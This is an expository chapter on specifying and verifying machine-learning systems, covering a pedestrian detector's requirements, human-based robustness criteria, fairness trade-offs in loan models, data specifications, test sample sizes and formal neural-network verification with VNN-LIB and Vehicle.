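**What happens on failure?** The car needs a fallback, such as slowing down, for when conditions go out of range. The company also needs to decide what to do if the detector fails the test. It may be able to lower the car's speed instead of improving the model. At 18 km/h, the car needs only 5 metres to stop, including the reaction time, so a detector that can't see far enough ahead for 36 km/h may still be good enough.

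The result might look like this:

> In daylight, on a dry road without snow or fog, the detector finds at least 99.9% of people on foot, in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle while they are still at least 15 metres ahead of the car. It raises at most one false alarm per 100 kilometres. In other conditions the car slows to walking pace.

With labelled recordings, a programmer can turn the first two sentences into an executable check. Writing them down also makes it easier to notice gaps. Someone who steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead was never visible at 15 metres, so the detector would fail the check however well it worked, unless the company excluded such people from the requirement. Either way, the company has to protect them by some other means, perhaps by driving more slowly past parked vehicles.

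Strictly speaking, the quoted text is a specification. The requirement is that the car doesn't hit people, and meeting the specification ensures this only if the assumptions about the brakes, the road and the pedestrians hold.

### Using human vision as the standard

The company can use braking distance to calculate how early its detector must find people, but it has no similar formula for how much frost on the lens the detector should tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose measuring what people tolerate. If a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's answer, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They tried the method on recognizing whether a picture contains a car.

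1. They chose eight kinds of change that could be dangerous in practice, including frost, blur and altered brightness, with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision.
2. They measured how much each change degraded a picture. The measure, Δv, runs from 0 (no visible harm) to 1 (all visual information lost). It relies on a formula for image quality that matches human opinion well, because the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. Brightening helps in a dark picture and hurts in a bright one.
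3. They showed original and altered pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them whether there was a car.
4. They looked for the amount of change at which people began to do significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy held up to Δv = 0.84, and the consistency of their answers held up to 0.91.
5. They tested models on pictures altered by up to those amounts.

This produces two requirements for each kind of change. For frost, the first one is

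accuracy(frosted pictures with Δv ≤ 0.84) ≥ accuracy(original pictures).

The second requirement is consistency. For changes up to 0.91, the model should give the same answer before and after frost is added as reliably as it does when the change is minimal. A tester can check this without knowing whether the picture contains a car, which is useful where nobody has labelled the data.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many of the failures were small. On full-size pictures, frost reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image model, from 99.6% to 99.1%. The losses were larger on a set of low-resolution pictures, where changes in contrast reduced one model's accuracy by eight percentage points.

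The test is also stricter on models than on people. It counts people as unaffected unless their performance gets significantly worse. A model passes only if the results show with 95% confidence that it did no worse at all, so a model whose accuracy is exactly the same under frost would fail about 19 times out of 20. A team using this method would do better to allow a small, stated loss in accuracy.

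The requirement is lenient in another respect, because it compares a model only with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model passes even though it correctly classifies only a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones. The team would therefore need a separate threshold for accuracy. Human vision is also a questionable standard for a car. Drivers often fail to see people in dark clothes at night, and a detector should not have the same weakness if a different sensor could avoid it.

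Collecting the human data took about 17 minutes of total viewing time for each kind of change, but the data applies only to one task and one type of picture. The frost limit for accuracy was 0.84 on full-size pictures and 0.61 on tiny ones, so a company with a new camera might have to repeat the experiment. The study also tested car recognition, which is simpler than locating pedestrians.

The same group later extended the experiment in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 7,718 people to sort pictures into 16 categories and tested 14 kinds of change to the pictures. They compared people with 21 models on pictures ranging from intact to having no information left. No model matched human accuracy throughout, and blur caused the largest gaps. A few models did better than people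 on pictures that noise had almost destroyed.

They also found that people coped about equally well with four types of noise, and about equally well with five types of blur. Testers could therefore reuse one set of human results for each group, which would make such requirements cheaper.

The later study replaces the pass-or-fail limit with an index between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model is at least as good as an average person at every level of change. The index is more informative for researchers who compare models, but a customer who wants a requirement has to choose a threshold again. Retraining one model on frosted pictures from the whole range raised its accuracy index from 0.52 to 0.69, but the method provides no criterion for whether the customer should accept 0.69.

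### Requirements that cannot all be met

If the company lowers the score at which its detector reports a pedestrian, the detector will miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. A better model can ease this conflict by reducing both kinds of error. Some conflicts are worse because no realistic model can resolve them.

The best-known example concerns fairness. A bank uses a model to flag loan applicants it predicts will default. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B would default, so the groups' default rates, called base rates, are 50% and 20%. The bank writes down three requirements that each sound fair.

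- The model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups.
- A flag is equally reliable in both groups, meaning that the same share of flagged applicants would really default.
- Applicants who would repay are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups.

Suppose the model meets the first two, at 80% each. In group A it catches 400 of the 500 defaulters. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it must have flagged 500 people, 100 of them wrongly. In group B it catches 160 of the 200 defaulters and flags 200 people, 40 of them wrongly.

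| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters caught | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Applicants flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |

An applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, so the model breaks the third requirement. This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. If p is a group's base rate, c the share of defaulters caught and r the share of flags that are correct, then the share of repayers wrongly flagged is

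p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r × c.

If c and r are the same for both groups and p is not, the results must differ. The only exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches no defaulters. More data or a larger network won't remove the difference unless it eliminates wrong flags.

The bank could instead require the model to ignore which group an applicant belongs to, which is how Bollig's lecture notes define fairness. That doesn't guarantee any of the three equalities, and the model may still infer the group from other information. So people who agree that "the model must be fair" may want incompatible things, and they may find this out only when somebody writes the formulas.

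Someone then has to choose, and data scientists are not obviously the right people to do it. One data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed pointed out that tools can balance a model's treatment of groups, but only if the team knows in advance which characteristics to balance. The right choice depends on the application. A lender may have to disregard gender, while a medical system may need it.

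A data scientist in finance told Vogelsang and Borg that when accuracy conflicts with ease of explanation, customers usually prefer the model they can understand. Unlike the conflict over fairness, this one is not a mathematical certainty. It is also easier to settle, because the team can build both versions and show customers what they would give up with each.

### Deciding in advance or finding out

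Giunchiglia and colleagues propose settling requirements before collecting data, which many practitioners think is unrealistic. Vogelsang and Borg quote an earlier survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, who say that machine-learning projects cannot follow the conventional sequence of agreeing on requirements at the start and inspecting the product at the end, because nobody can estimate the achievable accuracy beforehand.

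In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners who work on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks for people. They conclude that teams repeatedly scope the need, build an agent, observe what it does and revise what they ask for. Through this cycle, a fixed specification gradually turns into criteria for judging behaviour.

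This describes how the interviewees work, but it does not show that their way of working produces better agents, or that they couldn't have written down more at the start. The Brazilian project can also be read in two ways. Perhaps nobody could have known the right categories without seeing some results, or perhaps the project went on for 15 months without an agreed measure of success because nobody with authority had to choose one.

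Separating the performance people need from the performance a model can reach resolves part of the disagreement. The 15 metres in the pedestrian example come from the car's speed and brakes, and no experiment with a model will change them. The company has to build a detector to find out whether one can find 99.9% of people at that distance. If none can, the company should not release the car at that speed. Lowering the requirement to 97% instead would be a mistake, because a team that sets its threshold only after seeing the score can always choose one that its model passes.

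For other requirements, people don't know what they need until they see an example. In the Brazilian project, the people who rejected the dictionary of categories could not say beforehand what they wanted. On a related task, a ministry agreed with the themes a prototype had produced, and one participant said the team's own models would have to do at least as well. Experimenting is a good way to find requirements like these, and a long document written at the start would probably have contained the wrong categories.

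European data-protection rules can make it awkward to wait before specifying which data a model needs. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees said a model might need about 20 of 100 pieces of personal information, but the team may not know which 20. The team then has to ask for consent to use all 100, and its lawyers later object that it collected 80 it doesn't use.

The obvious compromise, which the pyramid process would also allow, is to write a short specification, check early whether it is feasible, and then tighten it in stages. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes trying a version of this with EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company that wanted to detect online scams.

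The project ran from June to November 2025. In the first two weeks, the team went through a list of 60 common concerns about goals, users, infrastructure, models and data, and wrote an initial specification for three components. It then checked whether it had suitable data and algorithms. It also built a stand-in for the model that returned answers in the expected format, so that the software developers could start work before the real model existed. (The Brazilian government project could have used one, given the confusion over one category or three.)

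After that, each version of a model had its own metrics and acceptance criteria. One version, the "minimal valuable model", was good enough to use but not yet as good as the company wanted. The team delivered its first useful model within the first two of six development cycles, and its scam-message classifier performed better than the company's existing solution. According to one data scientist, the early specification also showed that response time mattered as much as accuracy, which limited the choice of models from the start.

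The ten members of the development team, the project lead and the company's business owner mostly liked the approach, but that is weak evidence that it works. The researchers' own laboratory had put the method together, and the first author helped the team apply it. No comparable team built the same system without the method, so the scam classifier might have been just as good without the 60 concerns.

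Some participants complained that the initial specification was long, and two junior developers found the method hard to learn. Others warned that without an experienced person to guide the discussion, the specification could become a document that nobody looks at again. Estimating how much work a model would take remained as difficult as before, and the business owner said they had seen no approach that solved this problem.

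## Stating what is assumed about the data

Once the company in the pedestrian example has settled on 99.9% at 15 metres, it needs pictures to train and test its detector. The pictures are evidence of what people near roads look like. They also act as an unwritten specification, because training adjusts the detector to reproduce whatever labels they carry. If the annotators never drew boxes around children on scooters, a detector that ignores those children is scored as correct, even if nobody decided that it should ignore them.

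A dataset can be both unrepresentative evidence and a specification of the wrong thing. Testing often misses these faults because teams usually test on pictures held out from the same collection. Bennaceur and colleagues point out that a learned model's behaviour depends on assumptions about the training data and the conditions of use, even if nobody has written them down. In terms of D, S ⊨ R, the dataset stands in for part of S, and part of D is implicit in how people collected it.

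### Covid-19 detectors that recognised adults

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course from chest scans. The researchers found 2,212 studies and examined 61 in detail. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

Sixteen of the 61 papers took their control group, the patients without Covid-19, from a dataset of children aged one to five, while their Covid-19 patients were adults. A model can do very well on such data without detecting any disease. Suppose the test set contains 100 adults with Covid-19 and 100 children without it, and the model calls every adult positive and every child negative. It scores 100%. In a hospital where 10 out of 100 adult patients have Covid-19, the same model reports it in all 100 and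 is wrong about 90 of them. It still meets the requirement "at least 95% correct on the test set". The domain assumption that failed was that the two groups of patients differed only in whether they had the disease.

Roberts and colleagues did not check what each of the 16 models had learned and say only that such models are likely to perform too well. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* gives more direct evidence from one project. The team used software that highlights the parts of a scan that most influenced the model's answer. In some scans it highlighted the shoulder, where medical experts recognised the bone growth that distinguishes children from adults. The team then traced the scans to their source and found that every "normal" and "viral pneumonia" scan came from a child.

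The children's ages were documented. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs*, which uses the same source for its proper purpose, states in one sentence that the scans show children aged about one to five at a single medical centre in Guangzhou. But the dataset also circulates under another name, and people have merged it into larger collections. One such collection combined several datasets without anyone noticing that one already contained another. In another case, researchers reported a test on outside data that included their training data.

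Testing would not have revealed such problems in most of the papers, since 47 of the 61 used only test data from the same source as their training data. A written rule that both groups must cover the same ages would have exposed the problem before training. A team needs the ages to check this rule, and 26 of the 37 deep-learning papers did not report the demographics of their data.

Matching the ages might not have been enough. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the scans. A model could still identify which dataset a scan came from, scoring between 0.92 and nearly 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a team that takes healthy and sick patients from different hospitals may train a model that recognises the hospital rather than the disease.

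### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even data without such a flaw may not determine how a model behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2022, first published online in 2020). These models may behave differently from one another in use.

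One of their illustrations is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the number of people whom each infected person infects per day at the start, and D, here the number of days for which people stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

per day. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not the two numbers separately. To take invented figures, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. With the first pair, each patient initially infects three others, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With the second, each patient infects 1.4 others, and the peak is under 5%. Both fit the early data equally well, and a hospital planning its beds would want to know which one is right.

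A neural network has millions of such unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet50 on the same pictures and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test set, the copies were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated pictures and 0.3 on brightened ones. The seed therefore affected accuracy much more on pixelated pictures than on brightened ones, and the ordinary test scores did not show this difference.

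They found similar differences in medical and language models. Models that detect eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models for skin conditions varied between skin types, although the figures for type V, the second darkest, are less certain because only 109 test cases had it. The seed also affected how much versions of the language model BERT relied on gender stereotypes, and which patients a model predicted would develop kidney injury.

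These models are old now, but researchers still find the effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings. On held-out speech from the same collection, the six versions' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the original collection did worst. All six started from identical weights, so most of the difference probably came from the order of the training recordings.

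When Ginjala and colleagues increased the data from 100 to 460 hours, the variation grew, but it shrank when they moved to a more diverse 960 hours. A model with a larger language component showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a gap of 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on unfamiliar speech.

A hospital may care less about average error than about whether a patient's diagnosis depends on the random seed used in training. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the others in their group. Yet the models in one group disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images, while those in another disagreed on only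 1.2% of the blood-cell images.

Models that the test "could not distinguish" may differ in quality. Their accuracy within one group differed by up to 16 percentage points, and a test that cannot detect a difference that large has too few cases. This is still a problem for a hospital that has to choose a model using the same data.

Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and passing a case to a doctor when their predictions differ. That would catch many arbitrary predictions but not an error that all the models share. For example, fifty models trained on the children's scans might well all have classified every adult as having Covid-19.

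Other evidence suggests that training can be stable across runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of small language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. Underspecification may therefore shrink as models grow. However, as the speech results show, models that agree on typical inputs can still differ widely under unusual conditions.

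D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under conditions that matter in use. Each stress test specifies something that the ordinary test score left open. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses which test to run and formalises the smallest one that can decide between two candidate models.

### What a data specification contains

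A data specification states what people assume about the data and what they require of it. One part is the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A short specification for the pedestrian detector might contain the following, with invented figures.

| Part | Example | What a program can check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and sources | Recordings from 12 towns, made with the car's own camera; at least 10% of the people are children | Each file names a town and a camera; the share of children is high enough | Whether the 12 towns resemble the places where people will drive |
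| Operational design domain | Daylight, a dry road, up to 36 km/h | Brightness, rain sensor and speed are within range | Whether the sensors capture what makes a scene difficult |
| Label definitions | People on foot, in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle; no posters | Two annotators agree on at least 95% of boxes | Whether both misunderstood the definition |
| Coverage | At least 300 people at each distance | Count them | Whether the list leaves out a condition that matters |
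| Freshness | No recording is more than two years old | Compare the dates | Whether the streets have changed since |
| Permitted drift | The share of dim pictures stays within 5 percentage points of the share in the test data | Compare the shares every week | Whether a larger change would harm the detector |

The simplest of these checks use a data schema, which lists the fields each record must have and the values they may take. A schema for the Covid-19 scans could have required an age of at least 18, and a program would then have rejected every scan from the control group. It would also have rejected scans with no age listed, which would have forced the team to find out who the patients were.

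A schema checks each record separately, so it cannot detect that a dataset has too many dim pictures. Detecting that requires comparing proportions or averages between two sets of data. Many such comparisons use a test of statistical significance, which can be a poor way to define permitted drift. If 20% of the test pictures are dim, a sample of 100 new pictures may contain 27 dim ones by chance. With a million independent pictures, even 20.2% is a statistically significant change, although it probably doesn't affect the detector. The specification should therefore state how large a change is acceptable.

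A runtime monitor runs checks while the system is in use. For example, it can slow the car down when the camera picture gets too dark. It usually can't check whether the detector is right, because nobody is labelling the pictures as the car drives.

Monitors that check only incoming data also miss changes in how that data relates to outcomes. If interest rates have risen, for example, fewer of a bank's loan applicants may be able to repay, even if their incomes and debts are the same as last year's applicants'. Researchers call this concept drift, as opposed to data drift, in which the inputs change. A specification can require the bank to compare predictions with repayments every month, but this will reveal the change only after borrowers start missing payments.

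Label definitions are probably the hardest part to check by program. Agreement between annotators is useful evidence, but two people can agree on the wrong answer. Logical rules can catch only contradictions, like those the ROAD-R team left in its labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues themselves find it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then correct its output.

### How far such checks are routine

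Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, brings together research on how companies build systems that depend on data. In that paper, data requirements cover sources, access rights, volume, format, meaning, freshness and quality thresholds. A data contract is an agreement on these matters between the team that produces the data and the team that uses it, ideally made before anyone writes the code that moves the data. If the contract specifies speed in kilometres per hour and the producing team starts recording it in miles per hour, that team has broken the contract, and an automatic range check may detect the change.

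Data validation is already a standard stage in production platforms such as Google's TFX, so executable checks on data are established practice, at least in companies that have built or bought such a platform. But Alenezi gives no figure for how many teams use schemas or contracts, and concludes that their benefit remains poorly quantified. A team may also check the format of its data extensively without checking whether the data represents the people its system will serve.

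Interviews with engineers suggest that this second kind of check is much less settled. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, spoke to ten people who work on critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Four said that they lacked guidelines for selecting training data, and the study attributes this partly to undocumented habits. Six described missing requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Five said that the safety standards their companies used did not give suitable guidance for machine learning. (Aviation regulators have since begun to set objectives for managing data.)

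The interviewees had trouble specifying monitors too. A model may output 90% confidence, but they did not know how high the confidence had to be for its answer to be safe to use. One interviewee could not see inside a model because the supplier kept the details secret. Cars also have limited computing power, so a monitor has to be small and fast. A monitor may also reject correct detections along with wrong ones. If it makes the car ignore a real pedestrian, it has created a new danger, so the company needs a requirement that covers the monitor and the detector together.

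Annotation has its own requirements. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) investigated them in 19 interviews on automated driving. Companies generally keep their labelling instructions under version control, measure agreement between annotators and draw on published standards. However, one interviewee called the definition of these requirements "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops while the data comes in. Teams may find out only during annotation that nobody has decided whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. They then change the instructions and send finished batches back.

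Some interviewees doubted that better writing could solve this. One said that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every detail. Another said that each attempt to specify unusual cases uncovers more exceptions. This is a good reason to expect the guidelines to be revised, but annotators still have to decide whether to draw a box, and without a rule each makes up their own.

One interviewee reported that fixing labelling errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start would have. The figure comes from one person, but it covers relabelling costs, which the study of 171 software projects did not measure.

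A finished specification can also go out of date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) conducted 16 interviews about what happens when models, sensors and rules change faster than documents. For example, a new camera may have a higher resolution, so that an object covering 20 square pixels is further away than before. A range originally derived from distance then no longer describes the same conditions, but a program would keep checking it without reporting an error. Saeeda and Abraham describe plausible ways for such gaps to accumulate but do not measure how often they cause failures.

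All three interview studies come from overlapping research groups in Gothenburg and rely mainly on people in or near the European car industry. They are good evidence of the difficulties in that setting, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

### How many test cases are enough

An engineer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed asked how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain and snow. Statistics can provide part of the answer for test data.

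Suppose the company wants to extend its pedestrian detector to four types of weather, three light levels and five distances. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations, or cells. In each cell, the company wants to be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people.

If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

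(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To bound the miss rate at 1%, the company needs about 300 people per cell, or 18,000 across all 60 cells, with no misses. To support the original target of 99.9%, it would need 3,000 per cell, or 180,000 in total.

Even these sample sizes are optimistic, because they assume the detector misses no one. Allowing one miss in a cell raises the number of people needed there from 300 to about 475. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 is ten times better than the 1% target, but it would miss about 18 of the 18,000 people and almost certainly fail in at least one cell. A detector that misses exactly 1% everywhere would pass in about three of the 60 cells by chance. The company therefore has to decide in advance how many misses to allow and how to combine the results across cells,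 and it will probably need larger samples.

The 300 people per cell are easy to find in sunshine but hard to find in rare conditions. If it snows 1% of the time, a tenth of the snowy recordings are in darkness, and a fifth of the people in those are at the greatest distance, then one person in 5,000 falls into that cell. A car that drove around recording would have to pass about 1.5 million people to find 300 of them. Distinguishing three kinds of clothing as well would triple the number of cells to 180.

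The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but frames from the same video are not. Suppose the 300 cases are 15 people in 20 frames each. If the detector misses someone in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ measures how similar the results for one person are, from 0 to 1. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames count as about 29 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

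The size of this effect depends on how people collected the data. Ginjala and colleagues checked it on a test set with 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers, and their margins of error changed by only 3% to 4%. They could not repeat the check on their main fairness dataset because it does not identify the speaker in each recording. A data specification should therefore require an identifier for each person, or at least for each group of related samples. Medical teams also need one to avoid putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test data.

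The bound also applies only to the version of the detector the company tested. If the company retrains it, even on the same pictures, a different seed may produce different errors in snow or darkness, as it did on pixelated pictures and unfamiliar speech. Strictly, the company has to repeat the test on each new version, though it can reuse the recordings as long as nobody has used them to improve the detector.

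A simulator can easily produce rare scenes. Bennaceur and colleagues describe the operational design domain as a set of adjustable quantities, such as a pedestrian's size and the weather, and have a program search for combinations in which a simulated car fails to brake properly. In their experiments, the search found failures with small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They count a failure against the system only if the scene is within the stated domain. A failure in extreme fog may instead mean that the domain needs a clearer limit.

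Such a search is good at finding failures, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the error rate, because the program looks for difficult scenes. It also covers only the quantities that somebody thought to include, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. Using the simulator adds another domain assumption, that a detector will fail or succeed on real snow as it does on simulated snow.

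The company can also promise less by excluding snow in darkness from the operational design domain. It then has five fewer cells to test and no longer needs the 1.5 million encounters, but the car needs a reliable way to recognise snow in darkness and slow down.

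## Writing a formal property of a network and proving it

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including pictures that nobody has taken, while a test with 18,000 people covers only those people. But a proof requires a formula instead of examples.

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, and in that respect it is suited to proof. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

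Reading a network's weights rarely reveals what the network does. Bollig compares two tiny networks with the same structure. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a reader can work out that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. People who want to prove something about a network therefore usually state it in terms of inputs and outputs.

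### Input conditions and output conditions

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual form of such a property. It consists of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, and a network f has the property if

P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) for every input x.

The arrow means "implies", so the output can be anything at all when the input doesn't satisfy P.

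Researchers have concentrated on local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it as

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′) for every x′.

Here x is a particular picture, x′ is an altered version, ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the alteration and ε is the largest size that counts as small. Many researchers measure this size as the largest change in any pixel value. With ε = 1/255, every pixel value may then go up or down by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

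This formula is appealing in large part because nobody has to define a pedestrian to write it. But, like the ROAD-R rules, it doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that reports a pedestrian in every picture counts as robust.

The oldest benchmark in the field has properties with more content. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the benchmark consists of 45 small networks that advise a pilot how to turn. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

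Property 1 is about an intruder that is far away and much slower than the pilot's own aircraft:

ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ y_coc ≤ 1500

The symbol ∧ means "and". The distance ρ is in feet (the limit is about 17 km), the speeds are in feet per second, and y_coc is the score for "clear of conflict". The property limits how high that score can be when there is hardly any danger. It doesn't guarantee that the network will advise "clear of conflict", because other advice might score lower.

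Property 3 is closer to what a pilot would care about. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The formal postcondition is that at least one of the other four scores is lower than y_coc. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the original properties, so people who understood the task decided what the networks should do.

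### Queries that describe a counterexample

A program that tries to prove such properties is called a verifier or solver. Most solvers accept queries in a language called VNN-LIB. Each query describes a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the property is false. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved.

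Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose somebody wants to prove that y is never more than 1. Leaving out the line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
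```

The first four assertions are the precondition, and the last is the negation of the postcondition. The person writing the query has to negate it, which is easy to forget. If the last line used `<=`, the solver would return "satisfiable" because almost any allowed input would satisfy the query, and a careless reader might think the property had been proved.

This query uses the second version of the language, which Roy, Antony and colleagues published in May 2026 in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. They list four faults in version 1.0.

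| Fault in version 1.0 | Consequence | Repair in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No defined syntax | Solvers accepted different, incompatible variants | A formal grammar |
| Too little expressivity | A query could mention only one network, with one input and one output | Several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values from hidden layers |
| No types | A query could not state whether its numbers were exact or rounded | A declared number type for every input and output |
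| No semantics | Nobody could prove that a solver had answered a query correctly, because the query had no exact meaning | A mathematical definition of what each query means |

The second fault ruled out some ordinary requirements. The diabetes rule, for example, compares the outputs of separate models for the same patient. To check it on two neural networks in version 1.0, someone would have had to merge them into a single file, and the solver would have checked a file that nobody used in practice. In version 2.0, a query can declare both networks and require them to receive the same patient's data.

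The repair to the semantics is incomplete because a query is about a network stored in a separate file, usually in a format called ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what a file format has to define, including the function that each network computes, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a query has an exact meaning once the network file has one. They also used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check the standard for consistency. A working group has been developing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but it has not announced a release date.

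VNN-LIB 2.0 also does little to make queries shorter. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a network with 792 inputs whose robustness property takes one line in mathematical notation and a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Version 2.0 still has no way to write "for every pixel", so people who want a readable specification need another language on top of VNN-LIB.

### From metres to numbers between 0 and 1

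The distance in property 1 of the ACAS Xu benchmark is 55,947.691 feet, but it appears as 0.6 in the benchmark's query. Networks learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so developers rescale the inputs, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a range. An expert on aircraft can't check a query written in these rescaled numbers, and if somebody makes a mistake in the conversion, the solver may give a valid proof of the wrong property.

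Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call this problem the embedding gap. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind whose speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of the road, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. At each step, a small network f receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′ and changes the car's sideways speed. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road.

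Daggitt and colleagues reduce this to a property of the network alone. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle,

|f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25.

This looks arbitrary, but a short calculation shows where the numbers come from. Let p be the car's current position and p′ its previous one. If nothing changed, the car would move sideways as far in the next step as it did in the last one and end up at 2p − p′. The network's correction and the change in the wind are added to that, so the next position is

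f(s, s′) + 2p − p′ + (change in wind).

Each reading is off by at most 0.25 metres, so 2p − p′ differs from 2s − s′ by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the middle, still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres of the middle, so the same argument applies to the step after that.

This is the relation D, S ⊨ R applied to a system with a neural network. D contains the limits on the wind and the sensor error, S is the inequality the network must satisfy, and R is the requirement that the car stay on the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that D and S imply R, without looking inside the network. A solver can prove that a particular trained network satisfies the inequality.

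The two proofs still have to be connected, because the network receives (s + 4)/8 instead of s. In the Vehicle language, the user writes the property in metres and includes this rescaling formula. The software then translates the specification into a query for a solver, an objective for training the network and a statement that Agda can use. Without such a tool, people have to write the property in three languages and judge for themselves whether the versions agree.

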